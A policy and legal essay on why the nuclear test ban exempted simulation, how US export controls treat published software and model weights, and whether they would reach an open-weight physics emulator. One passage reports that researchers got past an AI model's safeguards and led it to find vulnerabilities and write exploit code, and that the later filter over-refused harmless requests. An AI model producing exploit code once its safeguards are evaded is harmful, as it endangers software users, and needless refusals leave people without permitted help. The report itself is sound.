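Indonesia argued early on that the treaty should cover "testing through super-computer simulation", so that countries with nuclear weapons could not keep improving them. In June 1995 it formally proposed a ban on all testing, whether explosive or not. India's draft at the same meeting would have banned any release of nuclear energy from compressed nuclear material. Read literally, this wording would not have affected simulation, since a computer releases no nuclear energy.

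India later went further and wanted to drop the word "explosion" from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have brought simulation under the ban, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, quotes India as saying in January 1996 that the partial test ban of 1963 had driven testing underground and that it didn't want the new treaty to drive testing into laboratories. In August India named "advanced computer simulation using extensive data relating to previous explosive testing" among the technologies that would produce a new generation of weapons.

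### Why the nuclear powers refused

The main reason was that they were relying on simulation to replace the tests they were giving up. France said from the start that it had to be able to maintain its arsenal through technical advances, including simulation. It broke its own pause in testing with six explosions between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to prepare its laboratories to work without tests.

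American officials had wanted to keep the right to conduct small nuclear explosions, and some in the Pentagon favoured a limit of 500 tons. In August 1995 President Clinton accepted a ban on explosions of any size. One of his conditions was a well-funded programme to maintain the weapons without explosions, the stockpile stewardship described earlier. Britain attached similar conditions, and in May 1996 Russia issued a list that closely resembled Clinton's. Banning simulation as well would have undone this compromise, and the nuclear laboratories and their allies would probably have fought the treaty much harder.

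Verification was another obstacle. Mistry writes that a ban on laboratory testing would be hard to verify even with intrusive inspections, so a country could well break it undetected. India argued that the limits of verification technology should not determine what the treaty banned. This reversed its position of 1993, when it had asked for an effective and verifiable treaty. Indian negotiators felt that the balance between scope and verification had already been lost, and they had too few people to pursue both.

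The two sides also disagreed about how much simulation could achieve. John Holum, head of the American arms control agency, argued that keeping existing weapons safe was very different from confidently developing new ones. India thought that countries with plenty of test data could use simulation to do both. Holum's argument fits the Energy Department's view that simulation depends heavily on past tests, but that view also implies the treaty would restrict the established nuclear powers least.

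The Western powers also took India's demand for a disarmament timetable as preparation for refusing to sign, and barely engaged with its proposals against improving weapons, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). India did refuse to sign, and in May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. But when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, several countries that supported it shared India's concern, complaining that it did not adequately prohibit non-explosive testing.

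Countries that wanted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to cover more than explosions got a passage in its preamble. The chair's draft of May 1996 described an end to explosions as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". Thirteen non-aligned countries wanted the passage to say that the treaty should end such development, but Britain, France and the United States rejected the change. The passage describes an expected effect of banning explosions and does not oblige anyone to stop modelling.

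The five nuclear powers that kept the test ban from covering simulation were all parties to the agreement that forbade simulation to Iran 19 years later. Iran had itself proposed a draft test ban in February 1996 that revived Indonesia's wider wording. The record contains no case of a country with nuclear weapons accepting a limit on its own simulations. Iran, the one country that accepted such a limit, did so in exchange for sanctions relief.

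### What inspectors can detect

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, so the test-ban treaty's monitoring network can detect one from stations in other countries. A simulation produces no such signals. When North Korea carried out a small test in 2006, the network was only 60% complete, but 20 of its stations detected the explosion.

Negotiators also failed to agree on a ban on preparations for a test, which are easier to see than simulation. Germany and Sweden proposed the ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Australia objected that preparations would be hard to define, hard to tell apart from legitimate work and expensive to verify. All three objections apply more strongly to a calculation on a general-purpose computer.

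A ban on modelling can still be useful if intelligence agencies learn of a breach by other means, such as an informant or an unusual purchase, because a clear rule gives other governments grounds to demand an explanation or impose sanctions. Iran's agreement worked this way, since Blanc and the Brookings commentary both relied on intelligence to reveal any forbidden work.

Emulators would probably make even this harder. A large programme of conventional simulation may need a powerful computer, which somebody has to buy and house. Fine-tuning a physics foundation model can take so little computing that a user who already had suitable data would have little reason to buy conspicuous hardware. A rule against using an open-weight physics model for weapons would therefore mostly help governments act against people they had already caught.

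## Do controls survive publication?

American dual-use controls mostly stop applying once something is published. Software and technical information that anyone can freely obtain fall outside the EAR, so a program that needs an export licence as a private file usually needs none once its owner has posted it publicly. The government has made two exceptions, for encryption software and for files that machines can use directly to make guns. A separate law restricts information about nuclear weapons, even when a private citizen works it out from public sources. None of these rules led to the recovery of copies that people already had.

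### What counts as published

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the American rule as of August 2026, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Public websites, open libraries, conferences that anyone may attend and subscriptions that anyone can buy all qualify. Material also counts when its author submits it to a journal or an open conference and intends it to become public if accepted, so a scientist can send a manuscript and its dataset to a foreign reviewer without a licence.

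Published software is outside the export regulations, whereas an EAR99 item is still subject to their end-use and end-user controls. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item outside the regulations creates no obligations under them. Only the rules described earlier, on Americans who help foreign weapons programmes, still apply.

The exclusion depends on whether the owner has published a file, regardless of what the file can do. A company may need a licence to email an unpublished program to one foreign engineer, but it does not need one to publish the same program to the whole world. This makes more sense as a concession that officials cannot control what everybody can read, and that trying would harm science and free speech, than as a way to keep the program from a foreign military. The Wassenaar countries likewise exclude dual-use software that is in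 the public domain from their shared lists. Livermore's 1978 release of DYNA3D would count as publication under today's definition.

A second exclusion covers fundamental research, which the EAR define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Research still qualifies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or delays it briefly to protect a patent. If a laboratory decides to keep part of the work private, that part is subject to the EAR until the laboratory lifts the restriction.

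The exclusion does not remove other obligations. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) concerned a scientist whose Energy Department grant required the department to clear papers before publication. If the scientist published without clearance, the paper would still be outside the EAR, but the scientist could face penalties under other laws.

The State Department's rule for military information is narrower. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* compares it with the Commerce and Energy versions, which the table summarises.

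| | Commerce (EAR) | State (ITAR) | Energy (Part 810) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | Anything available without limits on further sharing, including online | Material in bookshops, libraries, patents or open US conferences; other public release needs official approval | Information generally accessible without restriction, or technology prepared for publication |
| Fundamental research | Work that researchers ordinarily publish, wherever they do it | Work at accredited US universities | Basic and applied research, but not industrial development |

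The ITAR's approval requirement matters most for the internet, since websites are not on the list of bookshops and libraries. In 2015 the State Department proposed an explicit rule that anyone must get authorisation before publishing military technical data, but it never adopted the rule. Lawyers can therefore still argue about whether a person who posts such data without approval has put them in the public domain or broken the law. The ITAR definition of public domain also refers only to "information", while the EAR name software as well, so a published program on the Munitions List may not be covered.

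### Encryption source code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department kept most encryption software on the Munitions List until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper describing the method. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

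Bernstein sued on free speech grounds under the First Amendment and won in a federal district court. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange scientific ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It expressed no opinion on object code. It also objected that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review.

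The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled before they could rule and let Bernstein post the paper and the code. The most famous ruling that code can be speech therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules so that he could post encryption code for students. The Commerce Department had told him that he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence to export an electronic copy. BIS still treats a printed book of encryption source code as outside the EAR, while an electronic copy of the code remains subject to them unless it meets the conditions for public release. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source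 code, but it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

By then the government had relaxed the rules. Under a January 2000 rule, people who posted encryption source code for anyone to use no longer needed a licence and only had to notify the government, normally by sending it the web address. Since 2021 BIS has required this notice only for code that uses non-standard encryption methods. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, because software companies were also lobbying hard and foreign firms were selling strong encryption.

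The old rules had not kept the software inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him. But the licence requirement burdened people who obeyed it, including two academics who spent years in court seeking permission to publish.

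### Files for making guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a single-shot plastic pistol on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told it to remove them while officials decided whether the ITAR applied. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites.

The company sued in 2015, and a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, declined the next year to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. The company posted the files under a licence and other authorisation from the State Department, according to the Second Amendment Foundation's *Defense Distributed v. Platkin*. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement.

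In January 2020 the US government issued rules moving most non-military firearms from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's Export Administration Regulations ordinarily don't control published information, so anyone could have ended the controls on files for 3D-printing guns by posting them online. The Commerce Department therefore wrote an exception for these files into the definition of "published". Lawsuits delayed their move to the Commerce list until 2021.

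The exception covers only software or technology for producing a firearm, or the frame or receiver that forms its core, under four entries on the Commerce list. The file must also be on the internet and ready for a machine such as a 3D printer to use. An essay about how guns work stays outside the EAR, and so may a design drawing that someone would have to convert before printing. The test is workable because an official can check whether a file is ready for a printer without guessing what the downloader intends.

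In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened the company with legal action unless it stopped publishing the files for use by state residents, according to Krause (2026), the opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* for the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers the state. The company took the files off its website at the end of that month and mailed them to customers on USB drives until November. The state then made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The company put the files back online in 2020, but now screens out people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey.

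The rules therefore changed how the original publisher behaves, and a foreign buyer can no longer order the files from the company. But the files had been circulating since 2013.

### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear weapons information is under a stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so a private person with no security clearance could in principle create Restricted Data.

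The best-known test came in March 1979, when the Energy Department learned that *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it from public sources and interviews and had never had access to classified documents. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren agreed, reasoning that wrongly restricting speech would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to a nuclear war.

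Warren kept the injunction in place even after a researcher for the defence found a sensitive weapons report on open library shelves at Los Alamos. The Energy Department had declassified it by mistake, and Warren held that such an error did not make the contents public.

In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its lawsuit the next day, before a higher court had ruled, and the magazine published the article that autumn. The injunction had delayed the article by about six months and made it far more famous.

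Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They suggest that its secrecy rules may have helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since only nine states and no terrorist groups are known to have them. That is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material could explain the same record. Their better example predates the Act. In 1940, American scientists led by Leo Szilard voluntarily withheld a measurement on graphite that was useful for building reactors. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and spent the rest of the war on a less convenient material.

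Szilard's colleagues withheld a result that nobody else had, and the German programme apparently never reached it. Morland, by contrast, put together his article from information that another amateur could also gather. A secrecy order binds only the person who receives it, so it works badly when many people can reach the same result.

### Copies already in circulation

A simple calculation shows how quickly recall becomes hopeless. Suppose a government orders everyone who has downloaded a file to delete it, and each person independently obeys with probability d. If N people have the file, the chance that no copy is left is

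dᴺ

A published model can spread again from one surviving copy, so an order to delete it works only if every holder obeys. If 100 holders decide independently and each is 99% likely to obey, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 holders it is about 0.004%. Real holders do not decide independently, and some would resist on principle, as happened with both encryption and the gun files.

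In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a magazine's website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, or from knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. The order bound the defendants, but many other sites had already put the program online.

An exception can still have some value after release. It can keep reputable websites and companies from hosting a file, make the file harder for casual users to find, and apply to new versions. Covering new versions might matter for physics models, since today's models need large improvements before engineers can rely on them. An order against an old version would do little about a determined user who already has it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work once weights are public,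 but only at certain points.

The government has used exceptions sparingly. The encryption exception shrank to a notice requirement, and the firearms exception covers only files ready to load into a machine. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) finds that controls on AI software have also been narrow, applying only to models whose weights are private. A physics model would be harder to describe in an exception than a gun file, because a car maker and a weapons designer could use the same weights.

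### Are model weights speech?

An exception for model weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge, as the encryption rules did. Its survival would depend partly on how judges classify weights. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment gives the developer little protection. If they are speech, and the rule targets what they do rather than any idea they express, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule that targets the ideas themselves faces strict scrutiny, which rules usually fail. An order stopping speech in advance, as in the *Progressive* case, is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

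The appeals courts disagree about when code is protected speech. The Sixth Circuit protected source code in general because programmers can use it to exchange ideas, whether or not a particular person does. Krause rejects that approach, arguing that it would also protect bank robbery, since robbing a bank is a very good way of teaching somebody to rob one. Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. The Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed because the company's complaint did not contain enough of this information.

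Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection if they can persuade a judge that their code is expressive. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices have not yet said whether they will take the case.

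Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but even an expert cannot learn much by reading billions of numbers. Weights mainly tell a computer how to make predictions. Rozenshtein allows for rare exceptions, such as somebody who distributes weights as a protest. There may also be a right to use a model, Rozenshtein grants, but most people use AI through the cloud and don't need the weights to do so.

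*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view of language models. Paradis argues that developers choose a model's training text much as an editor chooses articles, and that the weights encode that collection. On this view, weights can be protected even though people can't read them, just as a digital photograph is protected even though nobody can read its raw data. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, also told NTIA that the First Amendment might constrain rules on open models.

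Paradis's argument does not extend easily to a physics model, because it depends on the training data being speech, and a physics model's data are pressures, temperatures and velocities from a simulation code. Paradis sets aside models of subjects such as protein folding and assumes that they get the same protection as scientific data. Rozenshtein's answer on scientific data is that people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe the world.

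Krause's comparison to aeronautical charts also counts against protecting physics weights. Courts have treated the charts as products because pilots rely on them as tools rather than judging them as arguments. Engineers use emulators in much the same way. The best counterargument is that scientists publish weights partly so that others can test their claims, and the Ninth Circuit majority considered this kind of use important in Bernstein's case. Rozenshtein's point about the cloud is also weaker here, since adapting a physics model generally requires the weights. Physics weights probably have a weak claim to protection in the Third Circuit and a somewhat better one in the Sixth.

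The paper and source code published with a model have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights do. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint. The government would then have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which could be difficult if nobody has measured how much the model would help a weapons programme.

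Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Courts have long expected such protections when a licence affects speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge.

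Export controls would be more likely to survive a challenge under a system with deadlines and judicial review, but present export law does not fit that description well. In 2018 Congress exempted BIS's export decisions from the ordinary form of court review, although people can still bring constitutional claims. A system with deadlines and review would also require BIS to assess a model quickly and defend its reasons. With no published study of uplift from a physics emulator, BIS would have little evidence to put before a judge.

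## Would present law reach an open-weight physics model?

Under American law as of December 2026, a university could probably publish the weights of a general physics model without an export licence if it trained the model on public simulations. The government has tried three times since 2020 to control AI software or models, and none of those controls would have covered such a release. The law is stricter about versions that a developer keeps private and about Americans who help a particular foreign user.

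### Controls on AI since 2020

In January 2020 BIS used 0D521, its entry for items that no other entry covers, to require a licence for exporting a type of image-analysis software anywhere except Canada. The software trains a neural network to find objects such as vehicles or houses in satellite pictures. The control applied only to programs with all four features that BIS listed, including an interface for marking examples of the object and a function for training the network on them.

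BIS could write a similar entry for physics emulators, but it would be harder to draft because a network that predicts fluid flow has uses in many industries, while finding vehicles in satellite pictures is a single task. Publishing an emulator would also take it outside the entry, unless BIS added an exception like the one for gun files.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model weights themselves. Its new entry, 4E091, covered models whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The time needed to reach that threshold is

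years = 10²⁶ ÷ (n × R × 31.6 million)

where n is the number of processors, R is the number of operations each performs per second, and 31.6 million is the number of seconds in a year. Four processors running at the full speed of Nvidia's A100, 312 trillion operations a second, would need about 2,500 years. Wiesner and colleagues used four processors to train the General Physics Transformer. At the same speed, the day that PhysiX spent on eight processors comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/460,000 of the threshold. Even Nvidia's Cosmos would have stayed below it. Nvidia used 10,000 of its newer H100 processors for about three months, which at their full speed of roughly 990 trillion operations a second comes to about three-quarters of the threshold.

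BIS also exempted all openly published weights, however large the model, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It exempted closed models too if they were less powerful than the best open ones. Each stronger open model would therefore have freed more closed models from the control, much as faster ordinary computers kept pushing up the export limits of the 1990s.

BIS took theft of weights much more seriously than publication. *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), in the policy database AGORA, reproduces the conditions that approved data centres had to meet. The centres had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, and any connection fast enough to copy the weights out within six months had to go through a narrow, reviewed interface. The conditions ended with a statement that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

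The rule never had any practical effect on weights. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May of that year, found that the rule was still legally in effect although the department was acting as if it had repealed it. GAO also decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the original rule on 19 November 2026, which, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed 4E091 from the Commerce list.

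### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

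The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was right to compare what users could do with Fable 5 to what they could do without it.

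On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, and their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to the letter, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing.

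Cody's (2026) commentary *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is probably part of the explanation, but the government got new safeguards and commitments before lifting the controls.

### The legal basis for the directive

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that BIS often sends such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction. The article describes the power as familiar but the breadth of this use as unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign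 national in the world.

The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will get it.

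Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted several parts of the argument. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The department also treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had said in three published opinions that remote use of software generally is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS the power to control remote access, which suggests that many in Congress thought BIS lacked it. Finally, a provision about particular countries' intelligence services was an odd basis for a requirement that covered users in Canada and France.

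On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the steps that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology, including consultation with other agencies and public notice (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that BIS letters of this kind did not need the same interagency process as licences, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

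A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department has since withdrawn it, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful. BIS therefore keeps an untested power and could send a similar letter to another developer.

That power would be hard to apply to a physics model once its weights are public, because section 744.22(b) covers items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not subject to it. BIS could send a letter while the university still held the weights privately, but it is unclear whether the letter could stop the university from publishing them. The publication rule has only two exceptions, for encryption and gun files. Even so, BIS would probably argue that posting the file was itself an unlicensed export, and the university could raise the First Amendment in reply.

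### A university publishes its weights

Suppose an American university trains a general physics model on public simulations of fluids, heat and sound. It posts the weights and code on a public website under a standard open-source licence that lets anyone copy them. The table gives the likely answers to five legal questions about this release.

| Question | Likely answer | Settled or open |
|---|---|---|
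| Is the model on the Munitions List? | No | Largely settled for a general model, with doubt about a few entries that depend on subject |
| Does 0D999 cover it? | At most for North Korea and Iraq, and only before publication | Open whether weights are "software", but the answer changes little |
| Are the weights "published"? | Yes | Settled for standard open licences, open for some custom terms |
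| Do end-use controls apply? | Not to published weights | Settled |
| Do the rules on Americans' support for weapons programmes apply? | Yes, to the university's staff | Settled for a known weapons programme, open for anonymous users |

Lawyers usually start with the Munitions List, because an item that only the State Department controls is outside the Commerce rules. The university did not develop the model for a military item, and the definition of "specially designed" excludes general-purpose software if the developer has documents from the time of development to prove what it intended. The researchers should therefore keep their project plans. A few munitions entries depend on what a tool models instead of why it was made, so the university also needs to know which systems its training data cover.

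The Commerce list can mislead exporters, because an entry on it does not always mean that Commerce has jurisdiction. The list still contains nuclear entries 0D001 and 0E001, but according to the eCFR they are only cross-references, and the items themselves come under the ITAR.

Entry 0D999 covers software for hydrodynamic modelling, which, read literally, could include a network that predicts fluid flow. But the D in the number stands for software, and in 2025 BIS put model weights under a number with an E, for technology. If BIS still treats weights as technology, 0D999 covers the university's code but not the weights. This distinction has little practical effect, because the entry requires a licence for only two countries and publication removes that requirement. If 0D999 does not apply, the unpublished model would most likely be EAR99.

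The publication exclusion depends on the terms of release. A notice requiring users to keep the copyright statement is acceptable because it does not limit further sharing. A licence that forbids weapons use but lets people pass the file on is probably also acceptable, since the rule concerns restrictions on dissemination, but BIS could disagree. If the university approved each applicant and banned sharing, the weights would not count as published. They would stay subject to the EAR, and the university would have to consider every recipient's end use, a legal duty it would avoid by letting anyone download and share them.

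Once the weights are published, the end-use controls have nothing to apply to, even if the university later finds out that a missile factory has downloaded them. University staff still cannot knowingly help the factory use the weights, because the rules on support apply whether or not the tool is controlled. Posting a file publicly is unlikely to count as support for any particular user, but answering technical questions from someone who has described a missile project is more likely to. An anonymous user who reports a problem on the model's public forum falls between these cases, and the law gives researchers little guidance about how much they must find out about that person.

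### A private version with controlled data

An aircraft company might give the university export-controlled test data, which the researchers use to fine-tune the public model, keeping the new weights private. The private version would then be subject to the EAR, while the public version would stay outside them. The university can't rely on the exclusion for fundamental research if it accepted limits on publication in return for the data.

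It is unclear whether the fine-tuned weights inherit the classification of the data. In the heated rod example, an emulator with one adjustable number recovered the value 0.25 exactly from its training data. If 0.25 had been a controlled measurement, sending somebody the emulator would have disclosed it. Reading a measurement off 385 million weights is much harder, but a user can run the model and get predictions that depend on the controlled data, which may be just as useful. The State Department already applies its rules to a whole collection of files if part of it is directly related to a military item, so a cautious lawyer would probably treat the weights like the most sensitive data used to train them.

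The repealed 2025 rule let approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model as long as this took no more than 25% of the computation used to train the original. This test would not have helped in this case because it measured the amount of training, not its content. A short run on sensitive test results could matter more than a long one on public simulations.

Publishing the private version would not reliably solve the legal problem. If the aircraft data were under the ITAR, the university would need approval for public release, and posting them without it might be a violation. The release would probably also break the university's agreement with the company.

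### Access through a hosted service

The university might instead keep the weights on its own computers and let foreign engineers submit starting frames and receive predictions. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under BIS's older opinions, this is not an export of the software as long as users cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley's lawyers think the November 2026 rule narrows that position considerably without abandoning it. The new limits apply to large amounts of computing in data centres abroad, and a physics model of this size would use far less.

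The condition about controlled technology could still be a problem. If a customer used the service to predict the behaviour of a listed item, the predictions might be information required to develop it. It is unclear whether BIS would see them that way.

The June directive is also more relevant to a hosted model than to the public release, because a hosted model's weights are private and therefore subject to the EAR. BIS could at least try to stop foreign access with a letter. Awkwardly, a university that kept control of its model by hosting it would be more exposed to government action than one that gave the weights away.

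### Advice to a foreign user

The law is clearest when the university's researchers work for a foreign client. If a foreign pump manufacturer pays them to adapt the public model to its products, they generally need no licence for the work. But if they send the adapted weights privately to the manufacturer, the weights are a separate item subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99, and the researchers have to check whether the manufacturer is on the Entity List and how it plans to use the weights.

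If the client is designing missiles, the researchers would need a licence, even if the weights and every other file they used were free online. If the client makes items on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's rules on defense services could also apply. A researcher who advised as many organisations on a physics model as John Hallquist did on DYNA3D would have to check each one.

These rules work better than controls on the file because a consultant knows who the client is. They also cover the consultant's expertise, which is the most valuable part of the transaction because current models need someone who can prepare data and recognise a bad prediction. But they apply only to people under American jurisdiction, and a foreign consultant could do the same work with the same weights.

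### A release from China or Europe

American rules generally do not cover a model that foreigners train and publish abroad. Under the 2025 rule, if a foreign data centre trained a private model above the 10²⁶ threshold on chips subject to the EAR, BIS would have claimed jurisdiction over the weights and later fine-tuned versions, even if they were held in another country. The repeal ended that claim, and the rule would not have covered the physics models described earlier.

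Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List would restrict what others can sell to it, but would not by itself forbid Americans to download what the developer has already published. Treasury sanctions could go further and ban dealings with the company. In either case, an American who used the developer's model to help a weapons programme would need the same licence as one who used an American model.

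European and British law would lead to similar results for a university in Paris or Manchester. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common control list, based largely on the same international agreements as the American list, and national authorities issue the licences. The regulation exempts software and technology "in the public domain". It defines that term in nearly the same words as the EAR, but adds that copyright restrictions do not take an item out of the public domain. Britain has its own licensing system, built on the older EU regulation that it kept after Brexit, and uses the same basic exemption.

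The end-use rules differ more. Under the EU regulation, an exporter who knows that an unlisted item is meant for weapons of mass destruction must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. An American exporter with the same knowledge needs a licence straight away. The EU and Britain also restrict technical assistance for such weapons, though the EU rule exempts passing on information that is already public.

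There is some doubt about whether European end-use rules cover published weights. The public-domain exemption appears in the notes to the control list, while the end-use rules cover items that are not on the list, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption does not apply to those rules. American law is clearer, because published items are outside the regulations altogether. The difference would seldom matter in practice, because a European university that posts a file for everybody would rarely know about a weapons purpose.

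### Acting on something other than the weights

Khawam argues that after a developer publishes weights, export controls can work only at the right "chokepoints", places where somebody still controls something users need. The argument is convincing for the published file, since it can spread again from a few surviving copies. Finding suitable chokepoints for physics models is the harder problem, because they may differ from the ones that matter for large language models.

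Sensitive test data are probably the best target for controls. Few organisations have them, existing rules cover many of them, and a developer without them would need a suitable simulation code to adapt a public model to a military system. Expert help is also a reasonable target, because the rules on support already apply to it regardless of how the government classifies weights.

Chips are a much weaker chokepoint here, although the government has put most of its recent effort into them. BIS justified the November rule partly on the grounds that advanced AI could help with "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". But the rule's threshold is high enough to allow someone to train a model like PhysiX many times over. A threshold low enough to prevent that would also block much ordinary computing.

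None of these chokepoints would affect a user who only ran the public model on the civilian systems it was trained on. Controls on data and help can restrict adapting the model for a particular military use, but they can't keep a foreign engineer from using a general tool. Trying to prevent that is probably not worthwhile with current models.

### Would limits move users to foreign models?

Critics of limits on American open-weight models say users would switch to foreign ones. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China and would lead other countries to build on Chinese models. Most governments, universities and small companies can't afford to train a leading model, so they adapt a published one. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

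The June episode partly supports this argument. If Anthropic's tests were right, cutting off Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of the specific ability that worried the government. Physics models are probably even easier to replace, because they take far less computing to train than leading language models and foreign researchers already make them. Poseidon came from ETH Zurich in Switzerland, and the Fraunhofer group in Germany built on it without needing an American model.

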